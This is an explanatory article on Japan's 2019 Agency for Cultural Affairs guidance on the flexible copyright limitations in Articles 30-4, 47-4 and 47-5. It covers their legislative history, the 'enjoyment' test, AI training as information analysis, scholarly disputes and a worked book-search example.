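# Japan's 2019 "Basic Views" on the flexible copyright limitations (Articles 30-4, 47-4 and 47-5)

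## What the 2019 document is and the law it explains

The Basic Views are the Japanese government's explanation of Articles 30-4, 47-4 and 47-5 of the Copyright Act, which let people use works without the copyright owner's permission. Their formal title is *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*, roughly "Basic views on flexible limitation provisions responding to the progress of digitisation and networking". The Copyright Division of the Agency for Cultural Affairs issued the document on 24 October 2019, almost ten months after the articles took effect. The articles are broadly worded, and the document explains what they cover in practice, from training AI models to book search and plagiarism checks.

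The Agency (Bunkachō) is part of Japan's education and science ministry and prepares the country's copyright legislation. It relies for policy advice on the Council for Cultural Affairs, which studies subjects the education minister refers to it. One such request led to the Council's *簡素で一元的な権利処理方策について（中間まとめ）（素案）* (2021), a draft on simpler copyright clearance. The Council's copyright subdivision also wrote the April 2017 report that the three articles are based on.

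### Limitations in Japanese copyright law

Copyright gives an author exclusive control over acts such as copying, performing and transmitting a work. A limitation is a provision that allows some kind of use without permission. CRIC's text of the *著作権法* (1970), the Copyright Act, includes limitations for quotation and for copying material for lessons at non-profit schools, though a school that transmits the material online generally owes the copyright owner compensation.

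Japan has traditionally listed its copyright limitations case by case, while the United States also has a general clause that can apply in any situation, according to a primer on the amendment in the magazine *月刊IM* (2019). In *著作権法制の明日* (2017), the Keio University law professor Koji Okumura counted 34 limitations, eleven of them dating from 2009 or 2012. The weakness of a list is that a use just outside an entry infringes copyright even if it does not harm the owner.

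The 2018 amendment merged several narrow copyright limitations into three broad ones, called the flexible limitation provisions. Sawada, then a copyright officer at the Agency, writes in *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* (2018) that "flexible" refers to how much room a provision leaves for interpreting whether it applies.

- Article 30-4 permits any use of a work, by any method, that does not aim at anyone's enjoyment of the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. One of its listed examples is information analysis, the category that takes in machine learning.
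- Article 47-4 permits copies that merely support some other use of a work on a computer or network, such as caches, backups and temporary copies during repairs.
- Article 47-5 permits the operator of a search or analysis service to show a small part of a work alongside the results (minor use), and to make the copies needed to prepare for that.

Each article has a proviso, which withdraws the permission where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

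### From narrow exceptions to the 2018 amendment

In 2009 the Diet, Japan's parliament, added copyright limitations for web search, caching, the prevention of transmission failures and information analysis. The Agency says they were meant to address copying inside computers and networks, which technically infringed copyright even when it did the owner no unreasonable harm.

Japan already had an exception for data analysis nine years before the flexible provisions. Old Article 47-7 allowed people to record or adapt works to extract elements such as language, sound or images from a large body of information and carry out "statistical" analysis on them by computer. In *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* (2019), Takuya Akiyama, a former official of the Copyright Division, describes two faults industry found with the article. First, deep learning can involve algebraic or geometric analysis, so it might not count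 as statistical. Second, a company that had assembled training data could not pass it to anyone else.

Advocates of a broader rule also argued that Google took the Japanese search market because the law came fifteen years late and Japanese companies had to ask permission before indexing pages. But as Akiyama recounts, the Japanese engine goo was already crawling and copying pages without prior permission in 1997, and its operator switched to Google's engine in 2003, citing the size and quality of Google's database. The Council concluded in 2017 that it could not reasonably attribute the American engines' dominance to the missing limitation, although it did not rule out some influence.

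The government had come under pressure for something wider early on, and its intellectual property plan for 2009 called for a decision within the fiscal year on a "Japanese fair use" clause. In January 2011 the Council proposed something much narrower, exempting three types of harmless use: incidental use, use on the way to a lawful use, and use that does not involve enjoying the work's expression. The Diet enacted these in 2012 as four specific limitations, covering among other things works caught in the background of a photograph and tests for developing recording technology. Nobuhiro Nakayama, a copyright scholar who had campaigned for fair use, said that not a fragment of it seemed to remain. Okumura also quotes the then head of the Copyright Division, who conceded that new services just beyond the existing limitations, such as search engines, still had to be dealt with.

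The Agency took up that task in July 2015 by asking the public which uses the law was blocking. It received 112 submissions and gave priority to a handful, including search services for things not on the web, analysis services, copying in the back end of computer systems, and reverse engineering of software. The Council's working groups studied these until April 2017, when the Council reported. The cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 23 February 2018. The lower house passed it on 17 April and the upper house on 18 May, and the three articles took effect on 1 January 2019. The government promulgated the detailed rules, an implementing order and ordinance, only on 28 December 2018, four days before the articles took effect, according to the Agency's notice to schools and local authorities, *教育の情報化等を推進するための著作権法の改正について（通知）* (2018).

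The amendment reused article numbers, so older literature can be confusing. Today's Article 30-4 absorbed old Article 30-4 (technology tests) and old Article 47-7 (information analysis), and dropped the word "statistical". Today's Article 47-4 took over old Articles 47-4, 47-5, 47-8 and 47-9, and today's Article 47-5 grew out of the web search exception in old Article 47-6. Sawada explains that the Agency did not keep the old provisions alongside the new ones because a court might have inferred that the Diet meant to exclude any use missing from the specific list.

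### The three layers

The Council's 2017 report sorted uses into three "layers" by how much they are likely to harm the rightholder, and recommended a different drafting style for each.

| Layer | Likely harm to the rightholder | Drafting the Council recommended | Where it stands in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Normally none | Abstract and highly flexible | Articles 30-4 and 47-4 |
| Second | Slight | Fairly flexible, within a broadly defined purpose | Article 47-5 |
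| Third | Possibly substantial, but a public interest may justify it | Separate provisions, with the Diet setting the bounds of each | Limitations for schools, libraries, news reporting and the like |

The sorting is based on the view that copyright gives owners control over copying and distribution so that they can collect payment from people who want to read, watch or hear a work. A copy that never leads to anyone's enjoyment of the work does not deprive the owner of a sale, so Article 30-4 belongs in the first layer. Article 47-4 needs a further step, because a cached film does serve someone's viewing. The Kobe University law professor Maeda (2019) argues in *柔軟な権利制限規定について* that the owner has already had the chance to charge for that viewing, and that the cache creates no separate one.

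Article 47-5 belongs to the second layer because a search result that displays a few lines of a book gives the reader a little of the book itself. The Council accepted this small loss to copyright owners because the service produces new information. It also thought that licensing so many works was impractical, and that appearing in search results might help owners sell their works.

Only the first two layers received new flexible provisions. Automatic translation for foreign visitors and residents, one of the needs the Council had examined, fell into the third layer because a translation gives the reader the whole work. Maeda notes that the amendment left it out. Maeda also doubts that the second and third layers differ in principle, since in both a public benefit outweighs a loss to the owner, and the second layer just collects some of the cases where the loss is especially small.

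### Why Japan did not adopt fair use

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act permits any use a court finds fair after weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Japan's government began working towards a similar provision in 2009, so the Agency explains why it stopped short of one in a long note to the second question of the Basic Views.

The leading reason is that Japanese companies prefer clarity. The evidence is a survey that the Agency commissioned in fiscal 2016 and sent to 3,693 listed companies. Akiyama reports that about 80 per cent of those that replied would start a new business only if it was certainly or very probably legal, and about 60 per cent were reluctant to do anything that carried a risk of being sued. The survey also asked how far different styles of limitation would make it easier to expand a business:

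| Style of limitation | Companies expecting it to help |
|---|---|
| Specific conditions, plus anything equivalent | 69% |
| Specific conditions only | 65% |
| Conditions stated somewhat abstractly | 33% |
| Abstract factors for a court to weigh | 17% |

These figures need caution because only 469 companies, or 12.7 per cent, answered, and all were listed. The sample excluded start-ups, which have less to lose and more reason to risk relying on an open-ended rule. More than 60 per cent of respondents agreed that leaving questions to the courts would help the law keep up with the times, so they disliked a bare list of factors rather than flexibility itself. The most popular option, specific cases plus their equivalents, is close to the form of Article 47-4, while Article 30-4 combines its examples with a more abstract test.

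The Agency also argues that the public knows too little about copyright, so a vague rule would encourage accidental infringement. In a companion survey of 20,004 individuals, only about one in ten felt familiar with copyright law. Rightholders told the researchers about people who believed that promotional use was free, or that copying two thirds of a book counted as quotation.

Owners would then struggle to respond, because suing in Japan usually costs more than it recovers. There are no statutory damages (fixed sums that a court can award without proof of loss), and the loser does not pay the winner's lawyers. The Recording Industry Association of Japan reported spending about 100 million yen a year to fight infringement and recovering about 3 million.

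Finally, the Council thought that an elected legislature should choose between private rights and public benefits, and that a general clause would leave too many of these choices to judges. Copyright infringement is also a crime in Japan, and criminal provisions have to be clear enough for an ordinary person to tell what they forbid. According to Okumura's summary, the Council concluded that an ordinary person can apply the idea of "enjoying" a work but cannot predict how a court would balance social benefit against harm to the owner.

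Reactions to the compromise divided roughly by industry. Keidanren, the main business federation, supported it. The record industry feared that the more abstract a limitation became, the more copyright owners would have to put up with infringers who brazenly claimed to be acting legally. The Japan Association of New Economy and an internet users' group still wanted a general clause, arguing that nobody can foresee future uses.

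Okumura makes a more careful version of that last argument. Okumura expects the specific limitations, where they apply, to produce results close to those of fair use, but thinks Japan still needs a general rule for uses nobody has thought of. Okumura also thinks fair use is more predictable than its reputation suggests, because lower courts in the United States follow the Supreme Court's decisions closely. That is a fair answer to the charge of unpredictability, but it depends on having enough precedents, and the Council's point about the cost of suing suggests that Japanese courts would be slow to produce them. Maeda is more sympathetic to the amendment, arguing that the Diet should decide what counts as harm and leave judges to apply that standard. But Maeda lists parody, derivative works and the display of product photographs among the uses the amendment leaves unresolved.

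In *柔軟な権利制限規定を踏まえた環境変化*, a September 2019 talk to publishers, the lawyer Yamazaki (2019) described a different worry for them, a future in which others copy books and articles as mere "data" for AI and search and earn money from it, while authors receive nothing. Yamazaki advised publishers to make full use of the new provisions themselves.

### The document's form and legal standing

The Basic Views document is 76 pages long. The first 32 pages contain 43 questions and answers: four on the background, thirteen on Article 30-4, six on Article 47-4 and twenty on Article 47-5. The rest is a commentary on the amended articles and on the cabinet order and ministerial ordinance that implement them.

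The document does not bind courts. The Agency says so at the front and adds that judges will make the final decision on how the provisions apply to particular facts. A company that follows one of the document's answers can therefore still lose a lawsuit. Practitioners nonetheless treat the document as guidance, and a seminar handout from SOFTIC, the Software Information Center, calls it "the guideline". The legislative record also gives it some weight, because the Agency's explanation of "enjoyment" closely follows the answers that its official Nakaoka gave on the government's behalf in the Diet in 2018, which Maeda reproduces.

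The Diet appears to have wanted a document of this kind. In July 2018 the lawyer Masayuki Matsuda (2018) wrote in *平成30年著作権法改正・柔軟な権利制限規定概要と電子出版業務* that the government, the Diet and the Council's copyright subdivision had all called for guidelines or something similar to accompany the flexible provisions. The Diet most likely made this request in the supplementary resolutions that committees in both houses attached to the bill, although Matsuda does not quote them in that passage. Such resolutions are the usual way for Diet members to tell a ministry how they expect it to apply a law.

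On the cover, the Agency promised to update the text regularly as services developed and cases accumulated, but it seems not to have published a revised edition. The amendment notes in CRIC's text of the Act as in force on 21 May 2026 list no change to Articles 30-4 and 47-4 after the 2018 law and only a partial change to Article 47-5, in 2020, though CRIC marks that edition's amendment history as not fully up to date. The Council's separate paper, *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), addresses the new questions raised by generative AI and is also non-binding.

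## How to decide whether a use is for enjoyment, and why AI training is not

Article 30-4 is the broadest of the three provisions, and whether it applies depends mainly on whether a use aims at enjoyment (*kyōju*). This test follows from the economic reasoning behind the first layer, which is that the owner does not normally lose a sale when a use is not aimed at anyone's enjoyment. In the Basic Views, the Agency applies this reasoning to copies that no one ever sees, such as data stored in the back end of a communications system, and to copies that people see only for purposes such as testing a machine.

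The lawyer Matsushita (2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, cites a stronger version of this argument from Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University. Ueno compares the exemption for information analysis to the rule that using someone's trademark infringes only if the mark identifies the source of the goods. On that view, the exemption takes nothing from copyright owners, because their right never properly covered such uses.

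### The test, step by step

The Agency starts from the dictionary *Kōjien*, which defines *kyōju* roughly as accepting, savouring and delighting in something of spiritual or material value. It combines this with the economic argument to produce a test, set out in questions 6 and 7:

1. Work out what the act is directed at. It is for enjoyment if it is directed at satisfying someone's intellectual or emotional wants through watching, hearing or otherwise perceiving the work. An audience's enjoyment counts as much as the user's own.
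2. Check the user's account against the objective circumstances, including how the user exploits the work and what led up to it.
3. Ask whether enjoyment is an aim alongside any other. If it is, the use has a concurrent enjoyment purpose and falls outside Article 30-4, even if the main purpose is something else.

A use that passes must still go no further than its purpose requires, and the proviso can still exclude it.

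The Agency had listed the relevant circumstances more fully in January 2018, in papers for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The circumstances Matsushita quotes include the type of work, what the user said and did before and after the use, and whether there were measures to prevent enjoyment. The papers also distinguish perceiving a work, which is merely learning what its expression is like, from enjoying it, which is taking it in and savouring it. There can be no enjoyment unless a person perceives the work. When someone does, whether the use is for enjoyment depends on the circumstances, and the Agency's 2019 commentary calls for particular care in such cases.

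A use can be for enjoyment even if nobody sees the work while it is being copied. Matsushita cites an example from Sawada, the former Agency official, of a service that scans other people's books entirely by machine. The scanning is for enjoyment because customers will read the files afterwards.

Computer programs need a different version of the test, because people value a program for what it does. The Agency treats running a program to benefit from its functions as equivalent to enjoying it.

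### The three listed cases

Article 30-4 names three typical uses without an enjoyment purpose:

- testing to develop or commercialise technology for recording or otherwise using works
- information analysis
- use in computer processing, or in some other way, without any person perceiving the work's expression

The Agency explains in question 8 that these are examples meant to make the law more predictable. A use that matches none of them still qualifies if it meets the general condition.

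The drafting papers illustrate how the cases differ with software that looks for a particular person in a digital photograph. The software copies the picture into memory, compares facial features, adds the person's name to the stored original and deletes the copy. The Agency did not regard this as information analysis, which has to draw on a large amount of information. The software qualifies under the third case instead, because no one sees the temporary copy.

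### Where the line falls

Question 13 describes two manufacturers that copy works of art to test products they are developing for art reproduction. One is developing a camera or printer and checks for distortion and accurate colour. The other is developing *washi*, traditional Japanese paper, and checks how ink and gold leaf look and how durable the result is. The Agency treats neither use as being for enjoyment, but warns that copying more than such tests reasonably require could count as evidence of an enjoyment purpose.

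Question 17 also involves someone who claims to be developing technology, in this case to make films more moving, and who invites many members of the public to a "test screening". The Agency expects a court to judge the event itself rather than the developer's claim, and to find that the screening was for enjoyment. Even a sincere developer would struggle to avoid that finding, since it is hard to test whether a film moves people without letting them enjoy it.

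Research and teaching can also be treated differently. In question 14, a researcher copies texts to trace how the spelling of a word has changed, for instance in its *okurigana*, the phonetic characters that follow a Chinese character. Although this is basic research rather than a test of a particular technology, the Agency accepts it because the texts are only research material.

The "Basic Views" do not accept a drawing class at a private adult-education centre as a non-enjoyment use. The teacher copies famous manga as handouts, students copy by hand from manga they have bought, and the class projects the results on a screen to judge them. The Agency says such a class generally also has an enjoyment purpose, even if its main aim is to teach drawing, but does not explain further. The class probably differs from the researcher's case because the students are studying the artist's expression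 itself, while the researcher needs only the spelling of a word.

The third pair of examples concerns equipment. Copying music to check a loudspeaker's sound quality is a technology test, so it does not count as use for enjoyment. An electronics shop that plays commercial Blu-ray films all day so that customers can compare televisions is using the films partly for enjoyment. In question 7, the Agency reasons that customers will obviously also enjoy the films and that the shop knows this.

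The commentary later in the document adds that the shop took no particular steps to prevent customers from simply watching the film. It also describes the shop more cautiously, as aware only that customers *might* do so. This suggests that a demonstration designed to discourage watching could count as a use that is not for enjoyment, though the Agency does not say what measures would be enough.

### Reverse engineering and how to prove its purpose

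Reverse engineering means taking a program apart to find out how it works. It passes because the analyst wants to understand the program, while the owner's market consists of people who want to use its functions. In question 12 the Agency extends this to several related activities:

- converting a program's machine-readable code into source code and back again
- removing the part of a virus that hinders analysis
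- training people to analyse programs
- copying the software on an infected computer to preserve its state, then having a third party examine it

An analyst may even run the program, or print out the code shown on screen as a record, as long as neither is a way of benefiting from the program's functions. Since an analyst running a program can look like an ordinary user, the Agency suggests ways to document the difference, such as keeping a separate computer just for analysis and writing a report on the process and findings. It also notes that a licence may prohibit reverse engineering. The analysis would still not infringe copyright, but the analyst would have to consider the contract.

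### Why machine learning passes

In question 11, the Agency says that only a human can enjoy a work. Copyright protects the payments readers make, and an AI system that processes a novel is not such a reader. Recording works in a database as training data is therefore a non-enjoyment use.

The 2018 drafting papers based the same conclusion on the lack of human perception. During training, a computer copies works to its hard disk, memory and processor, extracts features and compares them, but it does not normally display the works to anyone. Without human perception there is no enjoyment, so Article 30-4 applies.

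In most cases, the Agency adds, training is also information analysis. The 2018 amendment widened that category considerably, as the Agency's commentary and a comparison of the old and new texts by SOFTIC show:

| | Old Article 47-7 | Article 30-4 since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of analysis | Statistical | Any, including deep learning |
| Means | Computer only | Computer or human |
| Permitted acts | Recording and adapting works | Any use, including transmitting and transferring them |

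Dropping "statistical" removed the doubt about whether deep learning was covered. Dropping "by computer" also helps people outside AI. SOFTIC's examples are photocopying newspaper articles or recording television programmes to analyse them.

The last row of the table matters most to companies that supply data. The Agency now accepts that a company may pass its training data to another developer, by transfer or over a network, as long as the data are used only for AI development. SOFTIC's examples include reselling a dataset to another analyst after the first analysis is finished. Matsushita calls the Agency's reasoning on this point almost circular, since it amounts to saying that sharing is not for enjoyment if the data are not for enjoyment. Under this condition, the supplier's position also depends partly on what the recipient does with the data, so a careful supplier would presumably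 limit their use by contract.

The exemption also applies to commercial developers. It covers unpublished works, unlike the old exception for technology tests. The Agency explains that anyone collecting large amounts of material from the internet cannot realistically check whether whoever posted each item was entitled to publish it. It also thinks that using an unpublished work does not in itself cause unreasonable harm if the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the work.

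The exemption also covers preparing the data. One example in the commentary is copying images to tag them for analysis, for instance by labelling what they show. A person may well look at each image to do this, so the example confirms that seeing a work is not the same as enjoying it.

Ueno (2026), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, considers the Japanese rule more robust than similar ones abroad. The rule does not restrict who may carry out the analysis or why, does not require lawful access to the works, and does not let copyright owners opt out. For these reasons Ueno has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning", but stresses that the phrase refers only to training and that a system's output can still infringe copyright.

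### Photographs turned into 3D graphics

Question 15 is the closest the 2019 document comes to generative AI. It describes someone who collects photographs of a place, extracts information about what they show, and builds a three-dimensional computer model of the place. The Agency accepts this as a non-enjoyment use because the maker wants the facts about the place and is not inviting anyone to view the photographs.

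The answer changes if viewers can perceive a photograph's essential expressive features in the finished graphics. These features are what the photographer contributed, not what the place looks like. Viewers who perceive them would be enjoying the photograph through the graphics, so the Agency concludes that Article 30-4 does not cover reproducing the photograph in that case.

The example seems to apply to generative models, which also take in existing works and produce something new. On that reading, extracting information is allowed, but reproducing expression for people to view is not. In the second situation, however, the Agency refers only to copying the photographs *into the graphics*. It does not say whether the earlier copies, made to extract the information, also lose the exemption if the maker intended that result from the start. For an AI developer, the answer determines whether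 training the model could itself infringe, or only its output.

### What scholars dispute

One difficulty with the test is that a use can fail it with very little enjoyment. During the upper house's committee debate in 2018, a member, Onoda, asked about playing a tune to develop a musical instrument. The Agency's Nakaoka answered that the exemption would not apply if the use also had an enjoyment purpose. Onoda objected that everything might count as enjoyment if a developer was moved by background music, and asked the government to exclude only uses whose main purpose is enjoyment.

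Maeda offers a solution that keeps closer to the text. The exemption in Article 30-4 depends on the purpose of the use, so incidental enjoyment does not defeat it. Maeda accepts that enjoyment as a secondary purpose rules out the exemption, but would overlook a trace of that purpose if enjoyment is not in substance an aim. This reading seems sensible, and some such tolerance is probably necessary if people are to test instruments. But the Agency has not endorsed it, and the Agency's art-reproduction examples do not support it, because in them the maker copies *solely* to check how a product performs.

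Relying on purpose may also make it hard to predict which uses are allowed. Maeda thinks ordinary people can usually tell by common sense whether a use is for enjoyment, and that courts can decide the remaining cases. Maeda divides enjoyment into two elements. A person perceives the work's expression and, through it, receives the thought or feeling behind it. Grasping the work's meaning at a very simple level is enough to satisfy the second element.

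Maeda lists two cases as open questions, and a SOFTIC seminar handout raises the same two. One is a music teacher who plays a piece to teach technique. The Agency's treatment of the drawing class suggests that this would count as a use for enjoyment. The other is parody, which borrows a work's expression to convey a different message. If understanding a work is enough to count as enjoying it, an audience that recognises the original and takes in its meaning is probably enjoying it, but someone could reply that the parodist's purpose is to convey the new message. Common sense works better for cameras and cinemas than for cases where people perceive a work closely for some further reason.

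The dispute that matters most for AI is whether information analysis can ever also have an enjoyment purpose. The Agency deals with mixed purposes in question 7 and machine learning in question 11, but does not discuss them together. The law professor Yasuyuki Echi and the former judge Makiko Takabe say that information analysis never can. The Act names it as an example of use without an enjoyment purpose, so on their reading anything that meets the definition of information analysis has no such purpose. The legislative history gives this reading some support, because the old exception for information analysis had no enjoyment condition, and Nakaoka assured the Diet that the uses it was meant to cover would remain exempt.

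Okumura, Maeda and the copyright scholar Toshiya Kaneko take the opposite view, according to Matsushita's survey of the debate. Ueno finds support for that view in Article 47-5, which also covers information analysis and lets an analyst show small parts of works with the results. Ueno considers it understandable that only Article 47-5 should apply when someone plans to output the works themselves. The existence of that article suggests that the Diet did not expect Article 30-4 to cover every use that begins with analysis.

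Okumura's narrow version depends on whether the expression in a training work reappears in the model's output. If only the creator's style reappears, nobody views the original expression through the model, so Okumura sees no question of enjoyment.

Matsushita agrees with Echi and Takabe but relies more on whether people can perceive the original works. A trained model generally consists of numerical weights in which no one can see those works. Any recognisable output comes from a later act, often by a different person, and the copyright owner can sue over that act. The automated book-scanning service poses a difficulty for this argument, because there too a machine does the copying and people read the result only later. Matsushita answers that a scan produces a readable book, whereas training produces only a model.

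That answer is persuasive when one company trains a general-purpose model and others use it. It is weaker when a developer trains a model so that it will reproduce particular works, because the model becomes a means of viewing them, much like the scanned file. Even then, Matsushita would keep training and output separate, mainly so that developers can predict the outcome. Matsushita was arguing against the Council's 2024 AI guidance, which accepts that information analysis can also have an enjoyment purpose.

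## What limits the exemption, and which provisions to try when it does not apply

Even a use that is not for enjoyment falls outside Article 30-4 if it goes further than necessary or, under the proviso, would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A use that is for enjoyment may still be lawful under another provision, and in question 5 of the Basic Views the Agency refers readers to Articles 47-4 and 47-5.

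### Necessity and the proviso

The Basic Views give no measure of how much copying is necessary. The closest they come is a warning, in the art-reproduction examples, about copying more than a test reasonably requires. A camera maker can probably tell how many paintings it needs to check a lens, but an AI developer would find it much harder to say when to stop collecting data, because its models tend to improve with more.

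Under the Act, whether harm is unreasonable for the purposes of the proviso depends on the type of work, its purpose and how it is used. In question 9, the Agency interprets this as a market test. The proviso applies if the use conflicts with a market in which the owner exploits the work, or obstructs a potential future market for it. The Agency applies the same test to other limitations with a similar proviso, such as Article 35 on copying for school lessons.

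The "Basic Views" gives only one example of unreasonable harm under Article 30-4. A company sells a large database arranged so that customers can easily analyse it, and someone else copies the database in order to analyse it. The copying would pass the enjoyment test, since nobody is reading the contents for their own sake. But the proviso excludes it because, in the Agency's view, the copying conflicts with the market for selling the database, whose customers pay to analyse it.

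"Database" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Under Article 12-2 in CRIC's text of the Act, copyright protects a database as a work only if its maker was creative in selecting or organising the information. An exhaustive file in alphabetical order may not qualify, though any articles or pictures in it keep their own copyright.

The example in question 9 largely continues the old law. SOFTIC's comparison shows that old Article 47-7 already excluded databases made for people who carry out information analysis. That exclusion depended on the database's purpose, whereas the database in question 9 is also on sale. The Agency's commentary later in the document returns to the old wording and does not mention a sale. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion covers a dataset that a university builds for analysts and gives away. Such a dataset fits the commentary's wording, but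 it is hard to see which market the copying would damage.

A bigger uncertainty is whether an ordinary novel or news article can also have a market for analysis, for instance if its publisher starts selling licences for AI training. The proviso would cancel most of Article 30-4 if every fee an owner might have charged counted as a lost market, but its words about future markets would have little effect if no such fee counted. The Basic Views do not settle this, and the Council returned to the proviso in its 2024 AI guidance.

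Companies had some reason to worry about the proviso, because the old exceptions for technology tests and information analysis had no such general condition. The Agency explains in question 10 that treaties allow only limitations that do not unreasonably harm authors' legitimate interests. Each old exception covered one specific situation in which lawmakers expected no such harm, so they left the condition out. Article 30-4 also covers uses that nobody can yet foresee, so it needed a safeguard.

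The Agency concludes that people can go on doing what lawmakers expected the old exceptions to permit. This is reassuring for existing businesses, but the market test depends on the markets that exist, or could develop, when someone uses a work. The Agency does not explain what happens if a market for analysis has developed since lawmakers wrote those exceptions.

### What people may do with the copies later

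Under Article 49, a person who uses a lawfully made copy for a purpose the exemption does not cover counts as having copied the work again, which can infringe copyright. A researcher who copies novels to study their vocabulary would need permission to read one of those copies later for pleasure. This rule is unusually strict, because reading a book does not normally require the copyright owner's permission.

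How strict it is depends on the provision under which the person made the copy:

| Copy made under | Later use that counts as fresh copying |
|---|---|
| Article 30-4 | Any use for enjoyment, including viewing |
| Article 47-4 | Any use outside that article's purposes, including viewing |
| Article 47-5, copies made to prepare a service | Any use outside that article's purposes, including viewing |
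| Article 47-5, excerpts shown with results | Distributing them or showing them to the public for another purpose |

These rules are still in CRIC's text of the Act as in force in May 2026. If the person's copy is a translation or adaptation made under these provisions, the person is treated as having both adapted the original and copied the new version.

Using data for a new purpose does not require permission if a limitation also covers the new use. The Agency gives the example of data collected before 2019 for statistical analysis and later used for another kind of analysis. The transitional rules still apply the old Article 49 to such data, and the new use may fall outside the original purpose, but Article 30-4 now permits that use.

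The caution in question 12 about licences that forbid reverse engineering presumably also applies to websites whose terms of use forbid data collection, though the Agency does not say whether such a contract term would be enforceable. Article 50 of the Act also prevents the limitations from affecting authors' moral rights, including the right to decide whether to make an unpublished work public. An analyst may therefore be able to copy an unpublished manuscript under Article 30-4, but cannot rely on that article to release it against the author's wishes.

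### Article 47-4: copies that support another use

The first paragraph of Article 47-4 covers copies that make the main use of a work smoother or more efficient. The Agency's examples include:

- a browser's cache of a web page
- a mirror server that shares the load of a busy site
- a university server that stores pages its members visit
- a video site's conversion of uploads to a common format

The second paragraph covers copies that keep a work usable or make it usable again. A repairer may move a computer's contents to another disk and back, a phone's owner may transfer its contents to a new phone, and a server operator may keep backups.

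Under Article 47-4, other uses qualify only if they are similar to the cases listed in the article. This condition is stricter than the one in Article 30-4. In question 21, the Agency explains that the general condition in Article 30-4 is clear by itself, while the listed cases help to define the one in Article 47-4.

The amendment also relaxed several older rules. People can now transfer works to a replacement device when they upgrade, not only when the old one is faulty. They no longer have a specific duty to delete temporary copies after a repair. A cache can be lawful even if the main use remains an infringement, because the copyright owner has no separate claim to payment for the cache.

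The proviso uses the same market test as Article 30-4. The Agency expects it to exclude someone who copies a work to a new phone and also keeps it on the old one, because the work is then available in two places. It would also exclude a video site that sharpens a low-quality upload while converting the file.

### Article 47-5: showing part of a work with a result

Article 47-5 is the provision to try when people will see or hear part of a work. Because this can harm the copyright owner's interests, Article 47-5 has more conditions than the other two articles.

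The provider must offer a service of a type on a closed list. One type is a search that tells people where to find something, for example by giving a book's title or a web address. The other is information analysis by computer. The cabinet can add types by order, and the Agency asked the public for suggestions after the law passed. A Council subcommittee found that the proposed services either were already covered by the list or clearly or probably could not meet the article's other conditions, so the cabinet had added nothing by October 2019.

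The two existing types, search and analysis, are broad. A search no longer has to begin with a user's request, so the Agency includes smart glasses that look up information about the person the wearer is talking to. Its examples of analysis include plagiarism checks, advice on medical treatment and a comparison of a user's singing with a professional recording. A single song can be enough for analysis because its sounds contain a large amount of information. A company may also present results produced by another company.

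The excerpt must be incidental to the result. In question 29, the Agency requires the result and the excerpt to be separable, with the result as the main element. For example, a few lines under a web address help the user judge whether to follow the link, and a passage from an earlier paper helps the user of a plagiarism checker judge whether the finding is sound. If the result is the work itself, as when a search delivers a whole article, the condition is not met.

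The use must also be minor, judged by the share of the work shown, the amount, the quality of the display and similar outward features, such as the size of a printed photograph in square centimetres. A worthy purpose does not justify a larger excerpt. In question 30, the Agency explains that this limit keeps the owner's loss small and applies only to what the public receives. Copying inside the system can be much more extensive.

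The exemption also depends on how the work was made available. Work that has appeared only on paper or in another physical form must have been published with the owner's authority. Work on the open web qualifies even if someone posted it without authority, but the provider may not show an excerpt knowing that the source is a pirated copy. Material from abroad counts as pirated if the upload would have infringed copyright in Japan. Article 30-4 does not specifically exclude known pirated copies, so an objection to their use under that article would have to rely on its general proviso.

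The implementing order and ordinance add three practical duties for companies that offer these services as a business:

- They must take reasonable steps to stop their stored copies from leaking, for example with a password or a computer kept off the internet. The Agency asks only for normal business security, and a leak does not in itself mean that a company broke the rule.
- They must check beforehand that the service meets the article's conditions, for example by reading a legal commentary or consulting an expert. A member of the company's own legal department can be the expert.
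- They must give a contact point for questions about the service. An existing enquiry form is enough.

The Agency's published explanations, including the Basic Views, count as suitable reading for the legal check. Article 48 also requires the provider to name the source of an excerpt where doing so is customary. Article 30-4 has no such requirement, since naming a source would serve little purpose when nobody is enjoying the work.

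Internet search services also need the consent of whoever set up a password restriction before using the pages behind it. They must follow customary instructions in a page's code or in robots.txt, a file where a site's operator can list pages for search crawlers to leave alone. Before 2019, search companies could not collect pages covered by these instructions, but the current rule only forbids showing them in results.

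These two rules apply to services that search for web addresses and return them, including an analysis service that also returns web addresses, but not to a book search that returns only titles and authors. Article 30-4 contains no equivalent rule. Under the Agency's 2019 explanation of the article, a robots.txt instruction did not by itself bar a developer from collecting pages for a non-enjoyment use.

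### A book-search service from start to finish

Suppose a company scans whole books so that people can search inside them. It answers each query with the title, the author and a few lines around the keyword.

The company first has to decide which article covers the scanning. According to the Agency's answer to question 16, this depends on the purpose of the scans. If the service displays only titles and authors, Article 30-4 covers them, because checking whether a word occurs in a book does not satisfy anyone's wish to read it. If the company also scans the books to show passages, that copying has an enjoyment purpose and falls outside Article 30-4. The company can rely instead on the second paragraph of Article 47-5, which permits the copying needed to prepare such a service.

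In practice, one set of scans would probably serve both purposes. The company would then be wise to follow Article 47-5 throughout, including its duty to prevent leaks, because a concurrent enjoyment purpose is enough to rule out Article 30-4. It may scan books in full, including out-of-print books that were once available to the public. It may also have another business do the scanning and supply the finished database.

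The next question is whether the display is minor. The document sets no numerical threshold, so the figures here are invented. If a novel has 100,000 characters and the service shows three lines of 40 characters each, the user sees 120 characters, or 0.12 per cent of the book, which is very likely minor. The same three lines would show the whole of a 100-character poem, which would be hard to call minor even though the amount of text is no larger. The Agency does not discuss users who piece together a longer passage from many searches, but a cautious company would limit how much of each book they can see.

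The company may add a picture of the cover if it helps users check the result. It must carry out the legal check, provide a contact point and name its sources where that is customary. It has to follow the robots.txt rule only if it also returns web addresses. If it later sells the scans as e-books, Article 49 treats it as having made new copies of the books, so it needs permission.

Small changes to the service can alter the outcome:

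| Change | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It searches dictionaries and shows one definition | May fail the proviso | One definition may be all the user needed from the dictionary |
| It searches films and shows a key scene | May fail the proviso | The scene may satisfy the user's wish to see the film |
| It becomes a list of one author's books, with extracts | Fails | Nobody is using a computer to search or analyse anything |

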